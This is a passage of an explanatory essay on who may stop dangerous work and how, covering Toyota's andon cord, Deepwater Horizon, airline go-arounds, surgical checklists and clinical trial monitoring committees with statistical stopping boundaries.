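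Shook's main evidence that a company can change this is NUMMI, a joint venture between Toyota and General Motors in Fremont, California. It opened in 1984 in a factory that General Motors had closed, where workers had gone on wildcat strikes and often more than 20% were absent. About 85% of NUMMI's first workers came from the old plant. General Motors managers doubted that it was wise to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it meant to give them "the obligation to stop whenever they find a problem". In return, it promised that a team leader would come to help within the job cycle of about a minute.

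Within a year, Shook writes, the plant went from the worst quality in General Motors to the best, and absenteeism fell to 2%. He uses the cord as his best example of why. But NUMMI also had new managers and a new production system, and it sent everyone who supervised others to Japan for at least two weeks of training. Its workers had recently lost their jobs and may have been keen to keep the new ones. Shook rejects that explanation because, he says, plenty of companies rehire people without such results. He worked for Toyota at the time, so he isn't a neutral source.

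A 1989 article in the socialist magazine Against the Current criticized the system of cords and lights as "management-by-stress". If every light on the board was green, managers could conclude that the line had slack and speed it up until yellow lights showed which workers were struggling, then adjust only those jobs. On this view, frequent pulls show how hard the company is pushing people as well as how free they feel to speak, and both could be true at Toyota. The number of pulls is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself, although it is still very hard to attribute just two a week in a large truck plant to a comfortable pace of work.

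More recent evidence is thin. As a young engineer at a General Motors engine plant in the 1990s, Graban met a worker whose managers told him to keep the line running when he wanted to stop it for quality checks. For Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026), he read roughly sixty anonymous reviews by workers at three Ford plants and found almost the same words in some of them. He acknowledges that these reviews can't establish how the plants operate. He also found a 2019 review from a West Virginia truck plant owned by Hino, then part of the Toyota group. The reviewer complained that team leaders were usually filling in for missing workers, so they weren't free to help anyone. If that was accurate, the plant could have had all of Toyota's equipment without having team leaders free to respond, which the system depended on.

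### Stop-work authority

Stop-work authority extends the same right to workplaces without an assembly line. *Stop Work Authority*, from the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, tells workers that they should stop work if they "think the working conditions or behaviors are unsafe". This standard requires much less evidence than the federal offshore rule, under which the danger must be imminent. A worker who sees a frayed rope on an idle crane could stop the job under the institute's wording, but might not be sure the federal rule applied.

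Unions tend to put more weight on what happens after work stops. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a guide for the United Steelworkers union, defines stop work authority as a right to stop unsafe work until someone has thoroughly investigated the potential hazard and dealt with it. The guide grew out of a procedure that a local branch of the union and site managers developed at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana. The federal rule leaves the restart to the person with ultimate work authority, so a manager could in principle decide that the danger has passed while the worker who called the stop still disagrees.

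*Sounding off to stop the hurt* (Routh, 2016), written for the US workplace safety agency, describes a disagreement like this at the Navitas plant in West Texas. Anthony Gonzales, a superintendent for a contractor, was about to start a welding job with his crew when they smelled gas. Monitors confirmed a leak three or four feet from where they planned to weld. The plant's staff covered it with a wet blanket and declared the area safe, but Gonzales refused to let his six workers continue. He was in a better position to refuse than most because he was in charge of his crew, everyone could smell the gas, and the monitors had detected it. A new labourer with only a bad feeling about the job would have found it much harder.

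The promise of no retaliation is meant to help people like that labourer. But even if a company keeps a written promise not to sack anyone, workers may worry about their reputation or their next contract. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees said they feared retaliation for stopping work, and it advises employers to thank workers who stop a job. It also warns that new recruits may be too uncomfortable to speak up and that experienced workers can become complacent.

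Nobody knows how often workers use the right, partly because many stops are never recorded. Researchers who watched operators at a water utility found that they stopped work frequently and didn't consider it significant. An operator might pause to check a valve or fetch a different tool, then carry on. A company that counted only formal stops would conclude that its workers hardly ever used their authority. Other researchers held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and found that stopping could be difficult even when workers had explicit written authority. They concluded that workplaces need to support that authority.

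Some people now want to adapt the idea to AI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that if the US government ever runs its own project to build human-level AI, technical staff as well as leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the authority to stop work. The rig was completing the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the crew. That night the well blew out. The explosions and fire killed 11 of the 126 people on board, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

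The crew had finished drilling and was sealing the well so that BP could return later to produce the oil. They had pumped cement into the bottom and were about to replace much of the heavy drilling mud above it with seawater. The weight of the mud had been helping to hold back the oil and gas, so they first had to check that the cement would hold without it. They used a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, closes the well and watches the gauges. The pressure stays at zero and nothing flows if the seal is good, so a rise in pressure means something is probably leaking in.

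The commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster reconstructed the test in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*. The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe and closed the pipe three times, and each time the pressure climbed again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to BP staff who survived, a Transocean supervisor explained this as a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up was pressing on the fluid below. BP's two supervisors on the rig then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a separate pipe running to the wellhead. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes. At about 8 p.m. the BP supervisors accepted the test as a success, even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400.

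The two pipes led into the same well, so their readings should have matched. Every industry expert the commission consulted dismissed the bladder effect. More likely, something had blocked the kill line or the crew had set up the valves wrongly, and the reading on the drill pipe was real.

Nobody stopped the job, partly because nobody had decided in advance what would count as a failed test. Neither BP nor Transocean had a written procedure for interpreting one, and government regulations didn't require the test. The commission thought the men had assumed from the start that the well was sound and kept looking for ways to explain the readings until they had convinced themselves. One of the BP supervisors mentioned the mismatch by phone that evening to an engineer onshore. The engineer replied that a properly set up test shouldn't give those readings, but the work went on.

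The crew was also under pressure to finish. The well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. In a survey of the crew a month earlier, 46% of respondents felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, although the surveyors considered the rig relatively strong on safety management overall.

Fear may have kept junior workers quiet, but the people who made the decision about the test had plenty of authority and apparently believed that the well was safe. A joint investigation by the US Coast Guard and the offshore regulator listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause. That is hard to dispute, but a right to stop doesn't help people who have convinced themselves that there is no danger. A rule that any unexplained pressure meant a failed test would have done more, because the supervisors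 would have had to prove that the well was safe before continuing. Toyota's line has the same default, since it stops if a problem isn't solved.

The crew began pumping seawater into the well. From about nine o'clock, the pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have been falling, but the crew didn't recognise in time that oil and gas were entering the well. Mud was spilling onto the rig by about 9:40, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

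The rig still had one emergency stop, a disconnect system designed to cut the drill pipe, seal the well at the seabed and free the rig to move away. After the explosions, the crew member responsible for the seabed equipment ran to the bridge to activate it. Witnesses remembered the captain telling him to calm down because they were not disconnecting, and someone else calling out that he needed the offshore installation manager's approval. The manager was Transocean's most senior person on the rig while it was connected to a well, but the captain was supposed to take command in an emergency. The Coast Guard found that command didn't pass to the captain immediately, and that he asked the manager for permission to disconnect. The crew member pressed the button at about 9:56, seven minutes after the first explosion.

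The rig didn't disconnect, probably because the explosions had already damaged the cables to the seabed, so it is unclear whether those seven minutes made any difference. The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, later concluded that an automatic backup had probably closed the cutting blades that night, but that the drill pipe had buckled and the blades punctured it without sealing the well. Pressing the button before the first explosion would have been much more likely to work, but the crew would have had to accept the huge cost of abandoning a well they still thought they could control.

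In 2013, the US government added stop-work authority to its offshore safety rules, and a requirement to name one person with ultimate work authority. The first change gave legal force to an authority the Deepwater Horizon's crew already had on paper, and the second addressed the confusion on the bridge. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018), one participant argued that workers should also help design and improve the safety system. On the Deepwater Horizon, that might have meant asking the crew beforehand what they would do if two gauges disagreed.

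### The stop button at Davis station

None of the riders who passed the trapped man at Davis station pressed the stop button beside them, even though they had no production schedule to meet, no supervisor to fear and no confusing gauge to interpret.

According to Perez, the man fell shortly before five in the morning, and riders passed him on the staircase beside the escalator. Two people pulled at him briefly, then moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and nobody stopped the escalator until 5:21.

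Bystanders are usually more helpful than this, so indifference seems an unlikely explanation. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. A fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying at the bottom of an escalator, whom tired commuters might take for drunk or asleep. But the two people who tried to pull him free evidently saw that he needed help, and they still didn't press the button.

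Passengers may not have thought of pressing the stop button. Most ride escalators for years without doing so, and few have ever seen anyone else do it. Workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pull the cord so often that a new recruit sees how it works within hours. An escalator rider has to notice the button, remember what it does and decide that the situation is serious enough, perhaps for the first time and while someone is choking. Only transit staff can practise this in drills, so a station that relies on passengers also needs someone watching the cameras who can stop the escalator.

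## Cockpits and operating theatres: rules that depend on someone speaking up

Unlike the passengers at Davis station, airline crews and surgical teams know their equipment, rehearse emergencies and work within a few feet of one another. But one person is in charge, and the others usually have to persuade that person to stop. Aviation and medicine have tried to make this easier, partly by training people to speak up and partly by requiring them to do so at set points.

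### The captain has the last word

In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (2013) makes the captain directly responsible for an aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may also break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. This makes sense because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its crew settles a disagreement. But it puts a first officer in a much weaker position than an oil worker with stop-work authority, because a first officer who thinks the captain is making a mistake has to raise the concern with the captain.

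Two accidents in the late 1970s showed how dangerous this could be. On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing on the same runway in poor visibility. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other accident in aviation. A bombing at the airport on Gran Canaria had diverted both aircraft to Tenerife, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*.

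The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, was the airline's chief flying instructor. When he first moved the throttles forward, his first officer pointed out that they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain stopped and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off but not permission to take off, and the captain set off anyway.

The controller told the KLM crew to stand by, and the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. Accounts differ on how much of this reached the KLM cockpit. *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977* states that the crew could have heard all the messages, though a shrill noise partly obscured the first. The Museum of Flight's *The World's Worst Aircraft Disaster* states that the crew heard only the controller's "OK" before the two transmissions blocked each other. Either way, the flight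 engineer heard enough to ask whether the Pan Am aircraft had left the runway. The captain replied emphatically that it had, and nobody pressed him. Spain's civil aviation authority listed that reply among the captain's four fundamental failings, along with taking off without clearance, in its *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978).

The first officer's objection had worked because it concerned a plain fact, and the captain could correct the mistake without embarrassment. The flight engineer had only a doubt, which he raised as a question, and a confident answer from the airline's most senior pilot was enough to settle it.

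### An hour of fuel

The crew of United Airlines Flight 173 had far longer to change their captain's mind. On 28 December 1978, as they lowered the landing gear on the approach to Portland, Oregon, they heard a thump and felt the aircraft lurch to the right. The cockpit lights didn't confirm that the main wheels had locked into place. The captain decided to circle at 5,000 feet while they investigated.

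He had about 13,300 pounds of fuel at that point and was burning 220 pounds a minute, so he could circle for about an hour. The NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the official US investigation, reports that the flight engineer checked the mechanical indicators on the wings, which showed that the wheels were down and locked, and that the airline's maintenance staff agreed the crew had done everything they could. The manual now allowed the captain to land, but he wanted to give the flight attendants time to prepare the passengers for a possible crash, and he set them no deadline.

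At 5:49 p.m. the first officer asked about the fuel, and the captain told him they had 5,000 pounds. The captain planned to land at about 6:05 with 4,000 pounds left, but the plane was burning 220 pounds a minute and would have had only about 1,500. When the captain mentioned waiting another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer warned that this would "really run us low on fuel here". But the flight engineer then filled in the landing card, discussed the fuel and the emergency preparations with the company's staff in Portland, and passed on the captain's confirmation that they would land at about 6:05. Later he reported 3,000 pounds remaining, and the captain sent him to check on the cabin.

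Just after six o'clock, the first officer said they were about to lose an engine. The captain asked why, and the first officer replied, "Fuel." The remaining engines failed over the next few minutes, and the aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb about six nautical miles from the airport. Ten of the 189 people on board died, including the flight engineer.

The NTSB blamed the captain for focusing on the landing gear and neglecting the fuel. It also criticised the other two crew members for failing either to grasp how serious the shortage was or to convey this to him. United's manual required crew members to tell the captain when they noticed a departure from safe practice, and both men did mention the fuel. But they gave him quantities in pounds and left him to work out how much flying time that left. Nobody said that the engines would stop at about ten past six. The first officer didn't tell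 the captain outright to get the aircraft on the ground until the first engine had failed.

### Teaching people to challenge the captain

The NTSB wanted airlines to train crews in assertiveness. NASA held a workshop on the wider problem in 1979, and United started one of the first courses in 1981. This training is now called crew resource management, or CRM. It teaches captains to brief their crews, share out tasks and ask for other people's views, and it teaches everyone else to offer their views. On Flight 173, a captain with this training might have told one person to watch only the fuel while the others dealt with the landing gear.

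Trainers also teach juniors a series of increasingly forceful statements, so that they don't have to choose between hinting and defying the captain. Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, proposed one in the 1990s with four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency warning. The first officer of Flight 173 might have begun by asking how long 5,000 pounds of fuel would last. If that didn't work, he could have said that they would have only 1,500 pounds left at 6:05, and then that they had to turn towards the airport immediately or the engines would stop. If the captain still did nothing, the first officer would have announced that he was taking control. The first three steps are forms of escalation, and the fourth is stop authority, for use in the rare case where the captain ignores the others.

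Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of CRM training in 2001. Crews generally liked the training and came away with better attitudes to teamwork, and many worked together better in simulators or on observed flights. But the reviewers couldn't establish that the training had made flying safer.

It is hard to establish whether crew resource management (CRM) training reduces accidents. An airline with a million flights and one fatal accident a year would need decades of records to tell whether a course had halved its accident rate. In that time it would also have bought better aircraft and installed alarms that warn crews they are about to hit the ground. Air travel has become much safer since 1978, and CRM probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

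### A stop rule that pilots usually break

Landings are a better test because they happen often and flight recorders show what the pilots did. If an approach is going badly, the pilots can make a go-around, which means abandoning the landing, adding power and climbing away, usually to try again. They can do this until they switch on reverse thrust after touching down.

In 2000 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, published a widely used list of criteria for a stabilised approach. The aircraft must be on the correct flight path, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. It must be flying at between its reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. The engines must be at a suitable power, and the crew must have finished their briefings and checklists. All of this must be true by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud, or by 500 feet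 in clear conditions. If the approach becomes unstable below that height, the crew must go around immediately.

This threshold is about as clear as one can be, because the airline fixes it in advance and the crew can read most of it from their instruments. Yet *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Foundation, reports that crews continue to a landing in 95 to 97% of unstable approaches. The percentages come from earlier studies, but airlines that tracked their own compliance privately gave the project similar figures. A couple of airlines claimed to comply almost every time.

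About 4% of approaches are unstable. In 10,000 approaches, crews would face about 400 unstable ones, go around on 12 and land from 388. Nearly all of the 388 end safely, which is part of the problem, because a pilot who breaks the rule and lands without trouble comes to think the rule is too strict. Blajev and Curtis describe the result as a normalisation of deviance.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. That looks too high. They multiply the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by 83%, the share they take to be preventable. Their summary takes the 83% from a study of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. Excursions make up about a third of all accidents, so on that evidence alone the figure would be nearer 27%. They also cite another analysis that puts the preventable share of all approach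 and landing accidents above 80%, but all these studies depend on someone judging afterwards what a go-around would have achieved. Even 27% would be a very large gain from following a rule that already exists.

### Why pilots carry on

Curtis's firm, the Presage Group, surveyed 2,340 pilots from around the world to find out why they break the rule. It asked each pilot to recall either a go-around or an unstable approach that they had continued. Many had experienced both, so the researchers chose at random which one to ask them about. This made it less likely that the two sets of answers differed only because cautious pilots described go-arounds and reckless ones described continued approaches.

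The pilots who had landed saw much less danger. On a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the situation had seemed, they averaged 2.4, while those who had gone around averaged 4.2. They also disagreed with the rule. Many thought an aircraft didn't need to be on the right path until about 800 feet, and that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500 feet.

Pilots who had landed from an unstable approach rated pressure from their employer near the bottom of the scale of influences on their decision, and their own experience at the top. Between 3 and 7% of pilots, depending on the group, said their airline reprimanded people for going around, while 43 to 50% said it reprimanded people for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots therefore have less to fear from management if they go around than if they land, but this hasn't been enough to make them obey the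 rule. Many factory and oil workers believe they are in the opposite position, with more to fear if they stop work than if they continue.

The interaction between the two pilots seems to have mattered more. Of those who had gone around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who had landed. Fewer than half of the pilots who had landed said the crew had discussed a go-around. Pilots who had landed also reported more discomfort about challenging a colleague or being challenged. In hindsight, many of them thought landing had been the wrong decision.

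These answers don't prove that a prompt from a colleague causes a go-around. Pilots may remember an approach as more dangerous because they abandoned it. Some abandoned approaches really were more dangerous, with wind shear and poor visibility both more common among them. Even so, the pilots who continued did so in silence strikingly often.

Managers weren't much of a check either. The project also surveyed 128 airline managers, only 34 of whom would estimate how often crews across the industry followed the rule. Their average estimate was 20%, about seven times the true rate, and the average rose to 34% when managers estimated the rate at their own airline. The rule required a go-around if an approach broke any of the criteria, but many airlines had set their monitoring software to report only approaches that broke more than one, so pilots could reasonably conclude that nobody minded the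 smaller violations.

### The go-around can go wrong too

Pilots also have a good reason to hesitate. A go-around is a normal manoeuvre, but a short-haul pilot might fly one only once or twice a year, and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years. The crew must suddenly add power, raise the nose, retract the flaps and wheels in the right order, and follow a new route that may take them towards other aircraft. About one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel.

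Blajev and Curtis examined 64 go-arounds from official investigations. They judged that 43 had created a risk, in most cases because of how the pilots handled the aircraft. Crews had delayed the decision in 39% of the high-risk cases but only 8% of the moderate-risk ones. The sample suggests that a late stop is worse than an early one, and that crews who have already thought about going around do it better than crews taken by surprise. It can't show how dangerous go-arounds usually are, because investigators mostly look into flights that went wrong.

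A sensible rule would therefore require a go-around only when landing is riskier than climbing away. The existing rule treats all unstable approaches alike, so an aircraft that is slightly too fast has to go around whether the runway is long and dry or short and icy. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to concentrate on the riskier cases and let crews adjust some limits within written guidelines, provided everyone agrees before the descent. This might win back pilots who regard the present rule as unrealistic. It would also give captains more room to argue for landing, so the agreement beforehand is important.

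In many cockpits, the pilot who isn't flying speaks up only if something is wrong. Silence could then mean that all is well, that the pilot hasn't noticed a problem, or that the pilot has noticed one but doesn't want to challenge the captain. Under the new guidelines, which the Foundation wanted airlines to test before it adopted them, the pilot who isn't flying would report the state of every approach at 1,000, 500 and 300 feet. If the approach was unstable, that pilot would say so at 1,000 and 500 feet, and at 300 feet would tell the pilot flying to go around.

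A first officer who has to say "stabilised" or "not stabilised" on every approach is reporting what the instruments show, not accusing the captain. Leaving out the call takes more nerve than making it. Blajev and Curtis would go further where airlines can afford it and have an automatic system make the calls, so that fear of the captain can't prevent them. They think this could be the single most effective way to improve compliance.

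### The surgical checklist

Surgeons borrowed a similar idea from aviation. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that makes the team pause three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that they have given any antibiotics, and count the instruments and sponges. They also introduce themselves by name and say what worries them about the case. A nurse with doubts therefore has a scheduled moment to raise them and doesn't have to interrupt the surgeon during the operation.

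Alex Haynes and colleagues made the checklist famous with the first large study of it, published in 2009. They compared patients' outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. The death rate fell by almost half, and the share of patients with serious complications fell from 11% to 7%.

In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study from Ontario, Canada, where the government had required hospitals to report whether they were using a checklist. They compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted one. Complications hardly changed, and the small fall in deaths could easily have been due to chance.

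| Study | Hospitals | Operations | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8, worldwide | 7,688 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101, in Ontario | 215,711 | 0.71% | 0.65% |

If the checklist had halved deaths in Ontario, about 380 fewer patients would have died in the three months after hospitals adopted it. In fact, about 60 fewer died. The study was large enough to rule out a 50% reduction, but not a reduction of 10 or 15%.

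Part of the explanation may be that the first study overstated the checklist's effect. Its result rested on a difference of about 24 deaths, and neither study had a control group, so other improvements at the eight hospitals could have contributed. Most of the fall in deaths came from the poorer hospitals. In the four richer ones, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals were more like the richer ones, and many probably already did most of what was on the list.

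The other explanation, which the surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published alongside the study, is that many teams in Ontario weren't really using the checklist. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and they had local leaders who introduced the checklist and trained people to use it. Ontario's hospitals had to report their compliance to the government, and almost all reported that it was nearly perfect. But a nurse can tick all nineteen boxes without the rest of the team taking part, and the hospital will report the same compliance as one where the team stopped and talked.

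Leape's explanation is plausible, but supporters of the checklist could use it to dismiss any disappointing result. A trial in Norway offers some independent support. Arvid Haugen and colleagues had two hospitals introduce the checklist to different surgical specialties in random order, and compared specialties that had started using it with those that hadn't. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though this too could have been chance. The checklist probably does prevent complications when a hospital introduces it carefully, but the evidence that it prevents deaths is weaker.

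### Experiments on speaking up

When someone in an operating theatre keeps quiet, it is hard to tell whether that person was afraid to speak up or saw nothing wrong. In a simulation, researchers can plant a mistake and see who objects.

In a 2014 experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 55 medical students each assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some of them, chosen at random, to speak up, discouraged the others, and then made a mistake on purpose. Of the students he had encouraged, 82% challenged him, compared with 30% of the others. That is a very large difference from a change in one person's manner, although these were students on their first day with a stranger, and experienced nurses may be harder to silence.

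Training the junior person seems to achieve less. In 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues gave practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up, either before or after a simulated operation in which they had reason to challenge colleagues. Those who had already taken the workshop were not significantly more likely to speak up. The obstacles participants described afterwards included being unsure there was a problem and assuming that a more experienced colleague knew something they didn't, neither of which has much to do with courage. The flight engineer on Tenerife may have had the same doubts. A 2020 review by Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe of attempts to encourage healthcare staff to speak up found mixed results.

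One workshop is not enough reason to give up on training juniors, especially as airline crews repeat their training throughout their careers. But hospitals that can afford only one course should probably send the surgeons. A surgeon needs only one sentence to ask for correction, and can say it during the pause the checklist already provides before the first cut.

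## Clinical trials: stopping rules fixed in advance and a committee that interprets them

A surgical team can often see that an operation is going wrong, but doctors testing a drug may not see that it is causing harm, because most of their patients are already ill. If someone with diabetes has a heart attack while taking a new diabetes drug, nobody can tell from that one case whether the drug caused it. To detect the danger, somebody has to compare how many heart attacks occur among patients on the drug and among similar patients who aren't taking it. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the US medicines regulator, uses this example to explain what a data monitoring committee does. The committee is a small group of experts who look at the results while a trial is running and advise on whether it should continue.

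### Why the people running a trial don't decide alone

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients receive the new treatment and which receive the usual one or a placebo. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know which one each patient is getting. The sponsor, usually a drug company or a public agency, is responsible for the trial, and doctors called investigators treat the patients.

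A trial may have to stop early because the treatment is harming people, because it works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo, or because the trial has become very unlikely to show any benefit.

In 1967, advisers to the US National Heart Institute recommended that outsiders review a trial's results as they came in, because the people who designed or ran it might not judge it objectively. Investigators who know the interim results can also bias the trial. A doctor who learns that the drug seems to be working might recruit different patients or check on them differently.

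Individuals keep some power to stop. The guideline for running trials from ICH, an international body of medicines regulators and drug companies, allows patients to leave at any time without giving a reason. It also says that in an emergency, an investigator should be able to find out without delay what a patient has been taking. These rights protect one patient at a time, but deciding about the whole trial requires evidence that neither the patient nor the doctor has.

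### What the committee can do

A committee can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. The FDA recommends leaving out the trial's own investigators and anyone with a serious financial interest in the result, and warns that people with strong views about the treatment may not be good choices. But the sponsor usually picks and pays the members, so the FDA accepts that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent".

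The committee can meet with the sponsor in an open session to discuss matters such as recruitment. It then compares results between the groups in a private meeting with the statistician who prepared the analysis.

The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but it normally can't order any of these, so it has less power than an oil worker has under stop-work authority. It can also suggest a lower dose, or a pause in recruitment until some uncertainty is resolved. In *Design and rationale of the Danish trial of beta-blocker treatment*, the plan for a trial in heart-attack patients, two cardiologists and a statistician advise a steering committee, which decides.

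A sponsor can reject the committee's advice, but if the committee's concern involves serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate. If it concludes that the drug is responsible, it must tell the FDA and the trial's investigators. Each hospital's ethics board can also protect patients there by acting on the committee's advice.

US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't give consent. The FDA recommends one for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. The agency's proposed replacement for that guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still a draft in July 2026. Under the draft, the committee's main job would still be to make recommendations, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024).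 ICH tells sponsors only that they "may consider" having a committee. *Clinical trials for medicines*, from the UK regulator MHRA, explains that ICH's general principles, but not its whole guideline, became legally binding in Britain on 28 April 2026.

### Why repeated checks need a stricter test

Even if a drug does nothing, one group will usually do somewhat better than the other by luck. Statisticians divide the difference between the groups by its standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance, to get a z-score. When a drug has no effect, a single test gives a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 5% of the time.

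The more often a committee checks a trial's results against the same threshold, the more likely it is to mistake chance for a real effect. If it checked five times at equal intervals and stopped as soon as the z-score passed 1.96, it would have about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that a useless drug had an effect. With twenty checks, the chance would be about 25%.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls as the data accumulate. For five equally spaced checks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the z-score needed at check k is

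z = 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Check | Share of data collected | z-score needed | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the probability that a single test would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug did nothing. Early on, only a very large difference can stop the trial. The final test is barely stricter than it would have been without the earlier checks.

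Imagine a trial of 2,000 heart patients, half of them on a new drug. At the third check there are results for 600 patients in each group, and 60 patients on the drug have died (10%), compared with 90 on the placebo (15%). The overall death rate is 12.5%, so the standard error is

√(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/600 + 1/600)) ≈ 0.0191,

and the z-score is 0.05 / 0.0191 ≈ 2.62. The boundary is 2.63, so the trial continues.

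If one fewer patient on the drug had died, the z-score would have been 2.71 and the trial would have crossed the boundary, so it would be strange to treat the two results as opposites. The FDA describes such boundaries as guidelines and expects committees to use their own judgment. For example, a new worry about side effects might lead a committee to continue a trial that has crossed its boundary. Stopping for benefit before reaching the boundary is harder to defend, because the false-alarm rate is then no longer guaranteed to be 5%.

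The FDA thinks a committee should usually demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Not every trial follows this advice. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, the plan for a trial of ways to restart the heart, set a p-value threshold of 0.0005 for stopping due to harm, with a single check after 450 patients. A rule that strict makes a needless stop very unlikely, but if the treatment is dangerous, more patients will receive it before the trial stops.

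Side effects are also hard to write rules for, because nobody can list them all beforehand. If a committee compared twenty unrelated side effects at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so someone has to decide which differences are medically believable.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that can develop into a fatal rhythm, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that expectation by comparing encainide, flecainide and moricizine with a placebo. It randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the three drugs.

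Lawrence Friedman and colleagues, who worked on the trial, described the committee's decisions in 1993. The original plan was to test only for benefit, but the committee also adopted a boundary for harm. In September 1988 it reviewed results that were coded to conceal which group was taking the drugs. One group had more deaths, but deaths were so few that the committee let the trial continue without asking which group it was.

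By the committee's meeting in April 1989, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo. The committee now knew which group was taking the drugs. The results had crossed the boundary for harm, and there was almost no chance that more data would show that the drugs saved lives, so the committee recommended stopping both drugs. The final count, which Debra Echt and colleagues published in 1991, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo.

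The committee let the test of moricizine continue because the drug hadn't shown the same excess of deaths. The test restarted under a revised plan as CAST II, which also ended early, after more patients on moricizine died or had cardiac arrests, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

CAST had its own boundaries, but the O'Brien-Fleming table helps show how strong the evidence was. The deaths in April 1989 correspond to a z-score of about 3.9. That is very strong evidence by ordinary standards, but it falls short of the 4.56 needed to stop at the first of five checks. A committee that required as much proof of harm as of benefit might have kept patients on the drugs longer. It made sense to accept weaker evidence of harm because these patients had nothing to gain from greater certainty.

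The FDA now recommends that committees have access to the real treatment assignments. A committee that needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit has to know whether the group with more deaths is the one taking the drug.

Stopping the trial also had drawbacks. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that CAST restricted the use of flecainide for decades and led doctors to prescribe other drugs that also had serious side effects. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to other kinds of patients, but it hardly justifies having continued the trial.

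### When the committee goes beyond the rule

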